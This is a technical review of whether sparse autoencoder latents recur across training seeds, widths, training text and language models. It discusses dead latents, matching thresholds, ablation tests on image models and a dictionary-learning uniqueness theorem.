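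It is also not unusual for around half the latents to be dead in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. In the standard GPT-2 SAEs of Braun and colleagues, 44% of latents were dead. In an informal online comment, Farrell reported runs with a different sparsity penalty in which half or more of the latents were dead, and described the outcome as similar to training with only an L1 penalty. These examples make a dead share of 54% plausible for the SAEs of Song and colleagues, but do not confirm it.

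The GPT-2 results also support this explanation. In the sparser ReLU SAE of Gerasimov and colleagues, only 0.3% of latents are unstable, about 50 out of 16,384. Almost all latents that died near their random starting points would be unstable, so this SAE can have very few of them. The two studies' ReLU SAEs thus appear to differ greatly in their number of dead latents, and the SAE with fewer agrees more across runs, as expected.

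A difference in training recipes could be responsible. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the usual practice, in which TopK SAEs have an extra loss term to revive dead latents and JumpReLU SAEs don't. Comparing types trained this way also compares SAEs with and without that term. Gerasimov and colleagues include the term in their general training setup and list no type as an exception. They apply it to any latent that has not fired for more than 20 batches, or about 164,000 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues waited for 10 million tokens.

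Some evidence suggests that dead latents do not dominate the score. On Pythia, the standard SAE scored highest with the strongest penalty, even though a stronger penalty should switch off more latents. Perhaps the number of dead latents changed little over the range, or better agreement among the live latents outweighed the effect of having more dead ones. Song and colleagues also found that standard and JumpReLU SAEs have many latents that fire rarely and match poorly. Leaving out dead latents would raise the standard SAE's score, but these rarely firing latents could keep it below TopK's.

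Whether the score should include dead latents depends on its purpose. Someone who wants to know whether a particular live latent would recur should leave them out. Someone choosing which SAE type to train should also look at how many reproducible latents a dictionary of a given size has. In the illustration, the standard SAE has only about 7,500 live latents, while the TopK SAE has more than 13,600 matched pairs with a cosine of at least 0.58. TopK would therefore provide more recurring latents at the same width, even if the standard SAE's live latents were slightly more likely to recur.

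### GPT-2 against Pythia and Gemma

The ranking may also reverse because the studies used different language models, which could matter as much as dead latents. The results that favour ReLU all come from GPT-2, while those that favour TopK come from Pythia and Gemma. None of the three studies tests this explanation by comparing ReLU with TopK on both GPT-2 and one of the other models.

The change in JumpReLU's score between Pythia and Gemma makes this more plausible. The model may also affect agreement through dead latents, if a penalty that works well on one model's activations switches off too many latents on another's. In that case, both explanations would be partly right. "ReLU is more stable than TopK" would be true of a particular recipe on a particular model, and researchers would have to check it again on each new model.

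### A comparison that would decide the matter

The easiest way to test whether dead latents explain the reversal is to recompute PW-MCC on Song and colleagues' existing SAEs, using only latents that fire at some minimum rate in both runs. If the standard SAE's score on Pythia rose from 0.47 to 0.83 or more, dead latents would explain the reversal, but if it rose only to about 0.6, they would explain just part of it. Counting the live latents that match at a threshold of 0.7 would also make the result comparable with the GPT-2 studies.

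Separating the effects of recipe and model would require new runs. The simplest design would be to train ReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, with the same width, training text, number of tokens and treatment of dead latents. If ReLU SAEs agreed more across runs on both models, the most likely cause of the conflict would be how the earlier Pythia runs treated dead latents. If the ranking still reversed between the models, the cause would have to be a difference in their activations.

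Sparsity is hard to hold equal across SAE types. Researchers can set it directly in a TopK SAE, but in types with a sparsity penalty they have to find the right penalty by trial and error. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, Gated SAEs tuned towards 64 firing latents had 54.5 to 61.0 on GPT-2 and 69.2 to 71.3 on Pythia-6.9B. Leask and colleagues point out that the original evaluation of JumpReLU compared SAEs with clearly different sparsity levels because of this difficulty.

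Comparing SAE types at equal sparsity may not be entirely fair either, because types can work best at different levels. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examined BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer that Song and colleagues used. It measured how similar the decoder vectors within one SAE are to each other, treating low similarity as a sign of a suitable sparsity level. Similarity was lowest at about 200 firing latents for BatchTopK and 250 to 300 for JumpReLU, whereas Song and colleagues found the highest agreement between runs at 80 and 40, respectively. The sparsity level that makes runs agree most may therefore not give the best features by other measures.

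Researchers comparing SAE types should therefore train each type at several sparsity levels and plot agreement against both explained variance and the number of firing latents. One type would be clearly more consistent if it agreed more at every level of reconstruction without using more firing latents. On GPT-2, ReLU is not clearly more consistent than TopK by this standard, because it needs many more firing latents for the same reconstruction. Researchers should also report the share of dead latents, as *Beyond SAEs* does for DINOv2, and agreement scores with and without dead latents, as Jedryszek and Crook do for their MNIST SAEs.

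## Overlap when width, data or the model also changes

Researchers often need to compare SAEs that differ in more than their seed, such as a public SAE and a narrower one they trained themselves. If a latent has no match in the other SAE, the cause may be the changed setting or the different seed. To separate the two, researchers also need to know how much SAEs overlap when only the seed changes.

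### Stitching SAEs of different widths

A wide SAE has latents that a narrow one lacks. Some may be finer versions of latents in the narrow SAE, while others may represent something it misses. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching, the experiment behind their 0.7 threshold, to tell these cases apart. They call a latent of the wide SAE novel if adding it to the narrow SAE lowers the reconstruction error, and a reconstruction latent if adding it raises the error.

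There are too many combinations of latents to test them all this way, so Leask and colleagues use decoder cosines as a shortcut. On GPT-2, they count a latent in the wider SAE as novel if its cosine with every latent in the narrower SAE is below 0.7. By this measure, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the wider SAE (43%) were novel compared with an SAE of 768 latents.

One of these latents fires on "make sure". An earlier forum post on the method, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, lists its three nearest neighbours in the narrow SAE. They fire on words such as "suggest", "surely" and "protect", and their cosines with it are only 0.30 to 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent is active, error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere for the narrow SAE and 0.29 higher for the wide SAE. The narrow SAE's overall error falls by almost 10% when latents with cosines of at most 0.7 are added to it from the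 wide SAE.

The other 879 latents have a close match, but the narrow SAE has only 768 latents. At least 111 of the 879 must therefore share a nearest neighbour with another, as expected if the wide SAE had split some of the narrow one's latents. Simply adding these latents would raise the error, so Leask and colleagues linked all pairs with a cosine above 0.7 and swapped each linked group as a whole. They turned the SAE with 768 latents into one with 1,536 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups, and continued in the same way up to 12,288. Both steps reduced the error on average.

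Some groups aren't simple splits, because a latent in the wide SAE may be close to several latents in the narrow one. For example, a latent for blue squares would combine one for blue with one for squares. Nearest-neighbour matching would count the blue-squares latent as recurring, even though the narrow SAE has only its parts.

At equal width, 94% of latents had a match under the same rule, compared with 57% in this pair. The difference in width, not the seed, therefore probably explains most of the unmatched latents. The split between novel and reconstruction latents also depends on the language model. A latent with a cosine of 0.5 would be novel on GPT-2 but a reconstruction latent on Gemma 2 2B, where the threshold is 0.4.

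### One pair of SAEs, 26% or 89%

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Cho (2025), in *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, compares SAEs that differ in width, seed, sparsity level, type or training text. Cho trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small, mostly TopK SAEs at layer 8, and counted a latent as matched if its nearest neighbour had a decoder cosine above 0.7. For SAEs of different widths trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, the results depend heavily on which SAE comes first:

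| Widths compared | Narrow SAE's latents with a match in the wide one | Wide SAE's latents with a match in the narrow one |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 and 6,144 | 89.3% | 47.2% |
| 3,072 and 12,288 | 89.2% | 25.6% |
| 6,144 and 12,288 | 72.8% | 39.4% |

The percentages in the two columns differ mostly because the SAEs have different numbers of latents. In the second row, 89.2% of the narrow SAE is about 2,740 latents, and 25.6% of the wide one is about 3,140. Under one-to-one matching, the right-hand figure in that row could not exceed 25%, even if every narrow latent had a match.

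The left-hand column is more useful for judging recurrence. A second SAE of width 3,072, trained with another seed, contained 83.5% of the first one's latents, fewer than the wider SAEs did. At width 6,144, an SAE with a second seed contained 65.9%, compared with 72.8% for the SAE twice as wide. A latent found in a narrow SAE may therefore be more likely to reappear in a wider one than in another of the same width. Searching a narrow SAE for a wide one's latents is less informative, because the narrow SAE has no room for most of them.

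### Different training text

Changing the training text had the largest effect in Cho's experiments. The SAEs in the next table all have 12,288 latents, and the two SAEs in each pair were trained on the same collection of text. TinyStories is a synthetic collection of children's stories.

| What differs within a pair | Trained on OpenWebText | Trained on TinyStories |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 54.9% | 55.7% |
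| SAE type (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU) | 53.9–60.2% | 42.8–45.4% |
| Sparsity level (k = 16, 32, 64) | 42.8–55.5% | 33.1–49.6% |

When the collection itself differed, the matched share was much lower:

| Collections compared | Matched latents |
|---|---|
| Pile and RedPajama | 29.5% |
| OpenWebText and RedPajama | 23.6% |
| OpenWebText and TinyStories | 15.5% |
| Pile and TinyStories | 11.5% |
| RedPajama and TinyStories | 6.2% |

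Cho concludes that the training text matters more than the seed, SAE type or sparsity level. Width appears to have a mixed effect, based on the previous comparison. The ranking of seed, SAE type and sparsity level is uncertain because their ranges overlap and each figure comes from a single pair. Two pairs of Cho's TinyStories figures are also identical to two decimal places, so some may be copying errors.

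The sizes of these changes are hard to compare. Replacing general web text with children's stories is a far bigger change than raising k from 16 to 32. But even switching between the Pile and RedPajama, two large collections of general text, gave a lower overlap than any change of seed, autoencoder type or sparsity.

Differences in seed probably don't explain the low overlap between SAEs trained on different text collections. Cho lists seed 49 for the SAEs trained on RedPajama and the Pile, and the same seed was available for the other two collections. If the compared SAEs all had that seed, they started from the same weights and still ended up less alike than SAEs trained on the same text with different seeds.

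GPT-2 is the same in all these comparisons, so an overlap of 6% cannot mean that the language model has different features. An SAE's training reduces the average error over the text it sees. An SAE trained on children's stories gains little from a latent for legal citations, even if GPT-2 represents them. Published seed overlaps, which mostly come from runs on the same text, are thus likely to be higher than the overlap between two research groups that choose their text independently. (One proposed remedy is to train on text generated by the language model itself, as *FaithfulSAE* (2025) does.)

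Drawing a new sample from the same collection of text is a much milder change than switching to a different kind of text. Cho's results concern a change in the kind of text, so they don't show that reshuffling or resampling one collection would be equally disruptive. Braun and colleagues found similar features in two standard SAEs whose seeds apparently determined both the sample of text and the starting weights.

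### Encoder and decoder matching

Cho also matched the SAEs by their encoder vectors and found fewer matches than with decoder vectors in every comparison. The proposed explanation is that the decoder responds mainly to reconstruction error, while an L1 penalty restricts the encoder. This can't be the full explanation, because most of Cho's SAEs use TopK, which has no L1 penalty.

Paulo and Belrose require both the encoder and the decoder to match, which helps to explain why they report less overlap between seeds than Cho does. Cho suggests that the lack of one-to-one matching slightly inflated the overlap in that study. This probably matters less than the encoder and decoder requirement, since switching between one-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching barely changed the counts in other studies of SAEs with equal widths.

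### More text of the same kind

Ghosh and colleagues changed the amount of training text while keeping its source the same. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's shared-feature rule. The results for Gemma 2 2B are:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder pick the same partner | BatchTopK: shared features | ReLU: encoder and decoder pick the same partner | ReLU: shared features |
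|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

The SAEs trained on 25 to 50 million tokens reconstruct activations nearly as well as the reference SAE, but they share fewer than half of its features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the features it would learn from more text.

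The cause of the rising overlap is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept the number of training steps fixed and used each selected activation only once. These statements conflict, because at their batch size of 2,048, a single pass over 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps and a pass over 500 million takes about 244,000. If the SAEs trained on less text also took fewer steps, their low overlap may be partly due to shorter training rather than a lack of varied text.

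### Runs that start from the same weights

In *Mechanistic Permutability* (2025), Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov compared SAEs from different layers of a language model. Their method needs no text and pairs latents by minimising the squared difference between their weights, after adjusting the weights for each latent's activation threshold. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the method's good results on the Gemma Scope SAEs depend on those SAEs sharing a seed, but they did not test this by repeating the matching on SAEs with different seeds.

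A common start can produce matches even between runs that have learned nothing in common. Suppose latent i starts from the same unit vector w in both runs, and each run turns it towards a direction of its own, u or v:

aᵢ = αw + √(1 − α²) u

bᵢ = αw + √(1 − α²) v

Here α is the cosine between the final vector and the starting one. If u and v are unit vectors perpendicular to w and to each other, the two final vectors have a cosine of α². With α = 0.5, the cosine is 0.25, which is below the usual threshold. But in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, 0.25 is about three times the best chance match among 16,384 random directions, so a matching algorithm would tend to pair the two latents. With α = 0.84, the cosine reaches 0.7 and the pair passes the threshold.

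Dead latents are an extreme case. If a latent never fires and no extra loss term trains it, its decoder vector may stay at its initial value. Two such latents would match almost perfectly across runs with the same initialization, even though they represent nothing, but would not match across runs with different initializations.

Starting two runs from the same initial weights can also lead to real agreement, because they are more likely to reach the same local minimum of the loss. A run with different initial weights might not learn the features they share. This could also happen between autoencoders trained on neighbouring layers, since those layers have similar activations. Such matches are useful for following a feature through the model, but they are weak evidence that the feature recurs across seeds.

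Ghosh and colleagues' runs probably started from the same weights. They list three matched pairs of latents, and in two of them the latents have the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the runs had different initial weights, the numbering would be arbitrary, and a one-to-one matching should pair only about one latent in the whole dictionary with the latent of the same number. With at least 16,384 latents, two such pairs among the three listed would almost never occur by chance.

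The two latents numbered 2782 have an average cosine below 0.2, and they may be partners mainly because both still partly resemble the vector they started from. If this is typical, it would help explain why latents have the same partner in the encoder and decoder matchings much more often than they have both cosines at 0.7 or above. The overlaps with the 500-million-token reference might also be lower if the runs had started from different initial weights.

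To separate the effects of starting weights and data order, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) compares two runs on Pythia-70M that had the same starting weights but different data orders, alongside six runs with different seeds. Attribution graphs estimate how changing a latent at one layer would affect the latents at the next, and Li tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's.

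When Li rebuilt the graph using latents from a run with a different seed, it captured 85% of the original's squared size with all of that run's latents available, but only 47% with just those that were firing, a loss of 38 percentage points. For the two runs that started from the same weights, the loss was 34 points, so the common start prevented only about a tenth of the 38-point loss. This result comes from a single pair with a common start. It also depends on which latents fire as well as on the directions of their vectors, so the vectors may still be more alike in that pair than between seeds.

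### Different language models

When the language model changes too, decoder cosines are no longer meaningful. The two models' activations may have different numbers of dimensions, which leaves the cosine undefined. Even if the dimensions match, the axes are arbitrary. Rotating all of a model's activations and adjusting its weights to compensate would leave its behavior unchanged, but its SAE's decoder vectors would point in new directions.

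Researchers can instead run the same text through both models and correlate the latents' activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) and *Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) both use this method. The correlation depends only on when and how strongly each latent fires, so rotating either model's activation space does not affect it.

For this reason, correlations between models are not comparable with seed overlaps based on decoder vectors. The two kinds of measure can agree well within one model. Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 SAEs of different widths and found that, for pairs of latents with a decoder cosine above 0.5, decoder similarity accounts for 87% of the variation in activation similarity. But that relationship can't be checked between models whose decoder vectors don't share a space.

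A map fitted between the two models' activations can provide a common space. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. One could then compare decoder vectors by cosine similarity, though the result would also depend on how well the map fits.

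Even with a common measure, a cross-model figure would reflect both differences between the models and differences in which features each SAE happened to learn. If 60% of one SAE's latents have a match in an SAE on another model, the models might share only 60% of their features, or they might share all of them while the SAEs learn different selections. To judge how much the models differ, researchers would need to train a second SAE on each model with a new seed and apply the same matching rule within each model.

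## What recurring and non-recurring features are like

Features that recur across seeds tend to fire more often than non-recurring features, and removing recurring features tends to harm a language model's predictions more. Both tendencies have many exceptions, such as frequent features that don't recur. Some features found in only one run also have a clear meaning.

### Firing rate

Song and colleagues sorted the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M by how often the latents fire:

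| Firings per million tokens | Pairs | Mean cosine | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 | 0.21 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 | 0.09 |

The average cosine rises steadily with firing rate, but the first and last rows together contain only 160 of the 16,263 pairs. Cosines also vary widely within each row, with some rare latents matching very well and others hardly at all. Rare latents explain only part of the disagreement between these two runs. The two rarest rows account for about 26% of the pairs' total shortfall from a cosine of 1, and the middle row accounts for 59%. Song and colleagues found a similar rise with frequency in synthetic data, which they attribute to the SAE devoting too little of its dictionary to rare features.

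In the 96-run GPT-2 ensemble of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable latents on 0.44%. Since 64 latents fire on each token, these averages imply that about 38 of them are stable, 3 are unstable and the other 23 recur in only some runs. Unstable latents make up a tenth of the dictionary but only about a twentieth of the latents that fire on a typical token.

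Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern in their SAEs on a Pythia-160M MLP. They counted how often each latent of one SAE fired over 10 million tokens and looked for its counterparts in eight other runs. The most frequent latents had a counterpart in every run, and the rarest had none. Between these extremes, however, many latents with poor matches fired more often than latents that all nine runs shared.

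These findings are compatible. Song and colleagues averaged the cosines over wide ranges of firing rate (each row of the table spans a factor of about 22), so a dip within one range would not show. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder vectors to match, which could exclude some frequent latents whose decoder vectors do recur. And even if frequent latents are more likely to recur, many of them can still fail to.

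The last point is clearest in results from Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, which mainly concerns how far one can compress the stored activations used to train SAEs. As a baseline, Yeung trained TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted a latent as matched if its activations had a correlation above 0.9 with those of some latent in the other run. Restricting the count to more frequent latents raised the matched share:

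| Latents that fire on more than | GPT-2, layer 6: latents | Matched | Pythia-1.4B, layer 16: latents | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of tokens | 4,860 | 23.1% | 7,088 | 18.5% |
| 0.2% | 2,927 | 27.0% | 4,510 | 19.2% |
| 0.5% | 1,421 | 33.7% | 1,525 | 25.7% |
| 1% | 654 | 40.1% | 353 | 46.2% |
| 2% | 201 | 47.5% | 73 | 58.2% |

Even among the GPT-2 latents that fire on more than 2% of tokens, over half have no match. The percentages are low partly because the criterion is strict. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, the GPT-2 figure in the first row would be about 59%. Training was also short, at 33 million tokens including repeats, and ten times as much training raised the matched share from 23% to 42%. Yeung's seeds changed both the starting weights and the order of the text, but changing only the weights gave almost the same result (23.3%), so the order seems to matter little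 here.

Firing rate predicts recurrence better when combined with activation strength. Yeung used these two properties, measured in a single SAE, to predict which latents would have a match in both of two other runs. The prediction has an AUC of 0.85, meaning a randomly chosen recurring latent ranks above a randomly chosen non-recurring one 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone with only one trained SAE can therefore make a reasonable but far from certain judgement about which of its latents would recur.

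Latents that recur across seeds are also more likely to recur when training is disturbed in other ways. When Yeung kept the seed but rounded the GPT-2 training activations to 16-bit numbers, 96% of these latents had a match in the retrained SAE, compared with 54% of the rest.

### Interpretability

To test whether recurring latents are easier to interpret, Paulo and Belrose had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each latent from 40 examples of text that activates it. They tested each description on 100 passages where the latent fires and 100 where it doesn't. The detection score is the share of passages that the model classifies correctly, so guessing would score about 0.5. A related test, fuzzing, measures whether the model can correctly identify if the latent fires on a highlighted token. The SAE's descriptions scored 0.72 on average, and a quarter of them scored above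 0.8.

Latents that appear in more of the nine runs have higher scores on average. But a significant fraction of the latents found in only one run also score well, so poor descriptions cannot generally explain why latents fail to recur. Paulo and Belrose give two examples from a comparison of two runs. One latent fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its assigned partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Another latent, for definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text, scored 0.91 and had a partner at 0.27. These latents might still have counterparts in some of the other seven runs, but anyone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed two patterns that are easy to describe.

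Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents are easier to describe. They used a different language model, Qwen3-32B, and only 14 test passages per latent, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose. The share of latents with a perfect score was about 4.5 times as high among stable latents as among unstable ones. The gap was much smaller at a threshold of 0.7, which about 77% of stable latents and 64% of unstable ones exceeded, judging by how many latents they kept for a later analysis.

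The later analysis concerns what the descriptions contain. Gerasimov and colleagues took the latents that scored above 0.7 and counted certain words in their descriptions:

| Word in the description | Recurs in under 5% of runs | 5–10% | 90–95% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 31.3% | 32.0% |
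| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

Unstable latents often respond to the spelling of a word, for example to words that begin with "Tor" or "Tro". Stable latents more often respond to a word's meaning or its role in a sentence, such as words about peace and calm, or "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. After seeing 100 labelled descriptions of latents, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 new descriptions into the two groups without being told what the groups were.

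Much of the change occurs between the first two columns. Latents that recur in only 5–10% of runs have descriptions that contain the word "phrase" five times as often as those of latents that recur in under 5%. The last two columns are almost identical. The focus on spelling is therefore strongest in the small group of latents that almost never recur, and would be a poor way to identify a latent that recurs in half of all runs.

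Gerasimov and colleagues also measured the variety of tokens each latent fires on, and found both narrow and broad latents in the stable and unstable groups. The unstable latents range from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments, while the stable ones range from single words and close synonyms to concepts with many possible phrasings.

There are exceptions in both directions. One stable latent fires on words that start with the letter L, and 11.3% of the stable latents' descriptions contain the word "substring". Firing rate may also explain part of the contrast. A particular word fragment is usually rarer than a common grammatical construction, so rare latents might tend to have descriptions about spelling whether or not they recur. Gerasimov and colleagues did not rule this out by comparing descriptions of stable and unstable latents that fire equally often.

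### What happens when latents are removed

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much latents contribute to the language model's predictions, which firing rates and descriptions do not show. They masked latents by setting their activations to zero before the decoder computed its copy of the language model's activations.

Unstable latents fire less often than stable ones, so masking equal numbers of each would be an unfair test. The test therefore compares masking N randomly chosen stable latents with masking 4N unstable ones. This more than makes up for the difference in frequency, because at the average firing rates given above, the 4N unstable latents fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the N stable ones (4 × 0.18% = 0.72%, compared with 0.44%).

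Gerasimov and colleagues first calculated the explained variance of the masked copy. They then replaced GPT-2's own activation at layer 7 with this copy, ran the remaining layers, and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. For each N, they repeated the test with ten random selections of latents. They also ran a version with the masked copy stretched back to its original length, since a shorter vector might itself disturb the later layers.

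Masking the unstable latents changed explained variance only slightly and made next-token prediction modestly worse. Masking a quarter as many stable latents hurt both measures much more. The paper plots these results without stating the values, so they show which group had the larger effect but not the precise ratio.

The masked unstable latents fire more often in total, so frequency can't explain why they matter less. On average, an unstable latent contributes less each time it fires. This may not be true of typical latents, because more of the stable latents fire very strongly, and a few of these in each random selection could cause much of the damage. The test also leaves out the 38% of latents that are neither stable nor unstable. The dictionary has only about 1,600 unstable latents, so a test with four times as many unstable latents as stable ones can include at most about 400 of the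 roughly 8,500 stable latents.

A latent with a small average effect can still be important where it fires. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on that token by 1. The average loss over all tokens would rise by only 0.0001, even though the model's prediction on that token would be much worse.

Narrow latents can affect a model's output. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined features that respond to a single token, in six language models and three families of SAEs. Removing such a feature lowered the model's logit for that token, the raw score from which it calculates the token's probability. For the same token, the feature could be necessary in one SAE family and redundant in another. The experiment did not separate recurring from non-recurring features, but many unstable latents are similarly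 narrow. A researcher studying how a model handles a rare name should therefore test the relevant latent directly, even if it belongs to a group with little effect on average.

### Whether matched latents mean the same thing

All the overlap figures based on decoder vectors assume that similar vectors represent similar concepts. Song and colleagues checked this for the same two Pythia SAEs. They generated a description for each latent separately, then had a language model rate how similar the two descriptions in a matched pair were, on a scale from 1 to 10. Each rating in the table is an average over 20 pairs:

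| Cosine of the pair | Similarity of the descriptions |
|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 1.7 |
| 0.113–0.195 | 2.2 |
| 0.195–0.336 | 3.3 |
| 0.336–0.580 | 4.1 |
| 0.580–1.000 | 8.3 |

The ratings support the assumption at both ends of the scale. Pairs with low cosines have little in common, and pairs in the last row usually have similar descriptions. But the last row covers cosines from 0.58 to 1, so the table cannot show whether pairs just above the usual threshold of 0.7 are as alike as those near 1. A vague or mistaken description would also lower the rating of a good match. Song and colleagues call the similarity of descriptions a partial proxy for whether two features are equally useful, for example in changing a model's behaviour.

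### Whether matched latents do the same thing

A more demanding test is to remove a latent, separately remove its match, and compare the two changes in the model's output. The most detailed results come from image models. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained five ReLU SAEs in each of three settings on DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li paired latents one to one by decoder cosine similarity and counted a pair as passing if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

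| Setting | Latents firing per token | All matched pairs that pass | Both cosines above 0.7 | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 304 of 512 (59%) | 0 of 2,048 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) | 0 of 1,222 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half width | 76 | 70% | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) | 0 of 544 |

The fourth column requires both the encoder and decoder cosines to exceed 0.7, similar to the shared-feature rule. In these settings, no pair that failed this requirement had the same effect on the output. Pairs that met it usually did, but at layer 6 of DINOv2 two in five did not.

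A short calculation explains why 0.7 is not enough. Before the later layers run, the squared difference between what the two latents contribute, divided by the squared size of the first contribution, is

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the activation similarity of the two latents, and r is the overall strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. The smallest possible error is 1 − (cρ)², which occurs when r = cρ. Li's limit of half the size corresponds to an error of 0.25, so cρ must be at least 0.87. If two latents have a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, even if they always fire together. Such a pair can count towards a published overlap even though replacing one latent with the other would exceed Li's limit.

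The later layers can enlarge or shrink the difference, but the error at the edited layer still predicts the outcome well. With the same limit of 0.25, its predictions were wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs on the first set of test images, compared with up to 3.4% for a rule based only on cosines. Li fitted the cosine rule's thresholds on a separate setting and got 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. Predicting that two latents do the same thing therefore takes a much closer decoder match than most studies require.

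Whether two latents match also depends on the encoder. As a check, Li copied each SAE and shuffled the encoder rows among the latents, leaving the decoder vectors in place. Each latent in the copy had a decoder cosine of 1 with its match in the original but fired on different parts of the images, and none of the 640 pairs passed.

These percentages may not hold for language models, and the SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 were unusually dense, with 552 latents firing at once. For GPT-2, Yeung reports that removing a latent shifted the predictions in the same way as removing its match from a run with another seed for 23.0% of latents. The same share of latents had an activation correlation above 0.9, though they may not be the same latents. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 manuscript, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares matching methods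 by removing matched latents and by substituting one for the other.

When a latent has no good match in the other run, several latents there might still share its function. Li tested this by fitting a weighted sum of all the second SAE's latents to the contribution of each latent in the first. Of the 544 to 2,048 weakly matched pairs in each setting, at most 11 passed. Yeung tried combinations of four latents on GPT-2 and could rebuild only 12% to 15% of the latents that had disappeared. Most missing latents in these experiments had therefore not just split into a few parts.

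## Theory and synthetic data: why runs diverge

A theorem from sparse coding gives conditions under which two runs must learn the same dictionary. SAEs trained on language models violate several of these conditions, and most explanations of why runs differ focus on one violation: the SAE has the wrong number of latents, the features are packed into too few dimensions, or training settles on a suboptimal solution.

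### When only one dictionary fits

Song and colleagues take their theorem from Hillar and Sommer's *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011). Suppose every data point has the form x = Af, where A is a dictionary with m columns and f is k-sparse, meaning that at most k of its entries are non-zero. Suppose also that another dictionary B, learned from the data alone, has m columns and reproduces every point exactly from k-sparse codes. The theorem gives conditions under which B must be the same as A apart from the order, length and sign of its columns.

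The first requirement is the spark condition on A:

if Af = Af′ and both f and f′ are k-sparse, then f = f′.

The difference between two k-sparse codes has up to 2k non-zero entries, so the condition is equivalent to any 2k columns of A being linearly independent. A d-dimensional space holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so k can be at most d/2. The condition also fails for k = 2 if any three columns lie in one plane, because those columns are then linearly dependent.

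The data must also cover the possible combinations of columns. Writing C(m, k) for the number of ways to choose k columns out of m, Hillar and Sommer construct a set of

N = k · C(m, k)²

codes that is large enough for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition.

The proof is easiest to picture for k = 2. Each pair of columns in A spans a plane, and the construction puts many data points in every such plane. Each point must also be a combination of two columns of B. Each plane contains more points than B has pairs of columns, so some of its points must use the same pair, and there are enough points that those sharing a pair determine the plane. So every plane spanned by two columns of A is also spanned by two columns of B. This determines the columns, since the plane through columns 1 and 2 meets the plane through columns 1 and 3 only along column 1.

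For a width of 16 and k = 3, C(16, 3) is 560 and the formula gives 940,800 points. With that many points, a single set of codes works for every dictionary. For one given dictionary and randomly drawn codes, Hillar and Sommer prove that k + 1 points for each set of k columns are enough, which comes to 4 × 560 = 2,240. Song and colleagues use 50,000 points in their smallest synthetic experiment, or about 89 for each set of columns, so the coverage is ample.

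For a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model, with 16,384 latents and k = 20, the first formula gives about 10¹³³ points and the second about 10⁶⁷, but Song and colleagues trained on 500 million tokens. There are about 10⁶⁶ possible sets of 20 latents, so almost none can occur even once in the training text, let alone 21 times.

### What follows for real SAEs

Both counts are sufficient, but neither is known to be necessary. Hillar and Sommer leave open how much lower the counts could be and mention computer experiments that succeeded with less data. Having fewer tokens than these counts therefore doesn't mean two runs must differ, and the high agreement between TopK SAEs on real models doesn't contradict the theorem.

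The theorem doesn't explain that agreement. It requires zero reconstruction error, and the TopK SAEs on GPT-2 leave 10% to 14% of the variance unexplained. Hillar and Sommer expect versions of their results to hold for noisy data but do not prove any. The theorem also assumes that the second dictionary has the right number of columns and the right k. It applies only to dictionaries that already fit the data, so it doesn't show whether training will find one.

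Song and colleagues try to connect the spark condition to a measurable property of a trained SAE. In their round-trip test, the decoder turns a k-sparse code f into an activation, and the encoder must turn that activation back into f. If every k-sparse code passes, the spark condition follows, because two different codes that decoded to the same activation would give the encoder the same input, and it could return only one of them.

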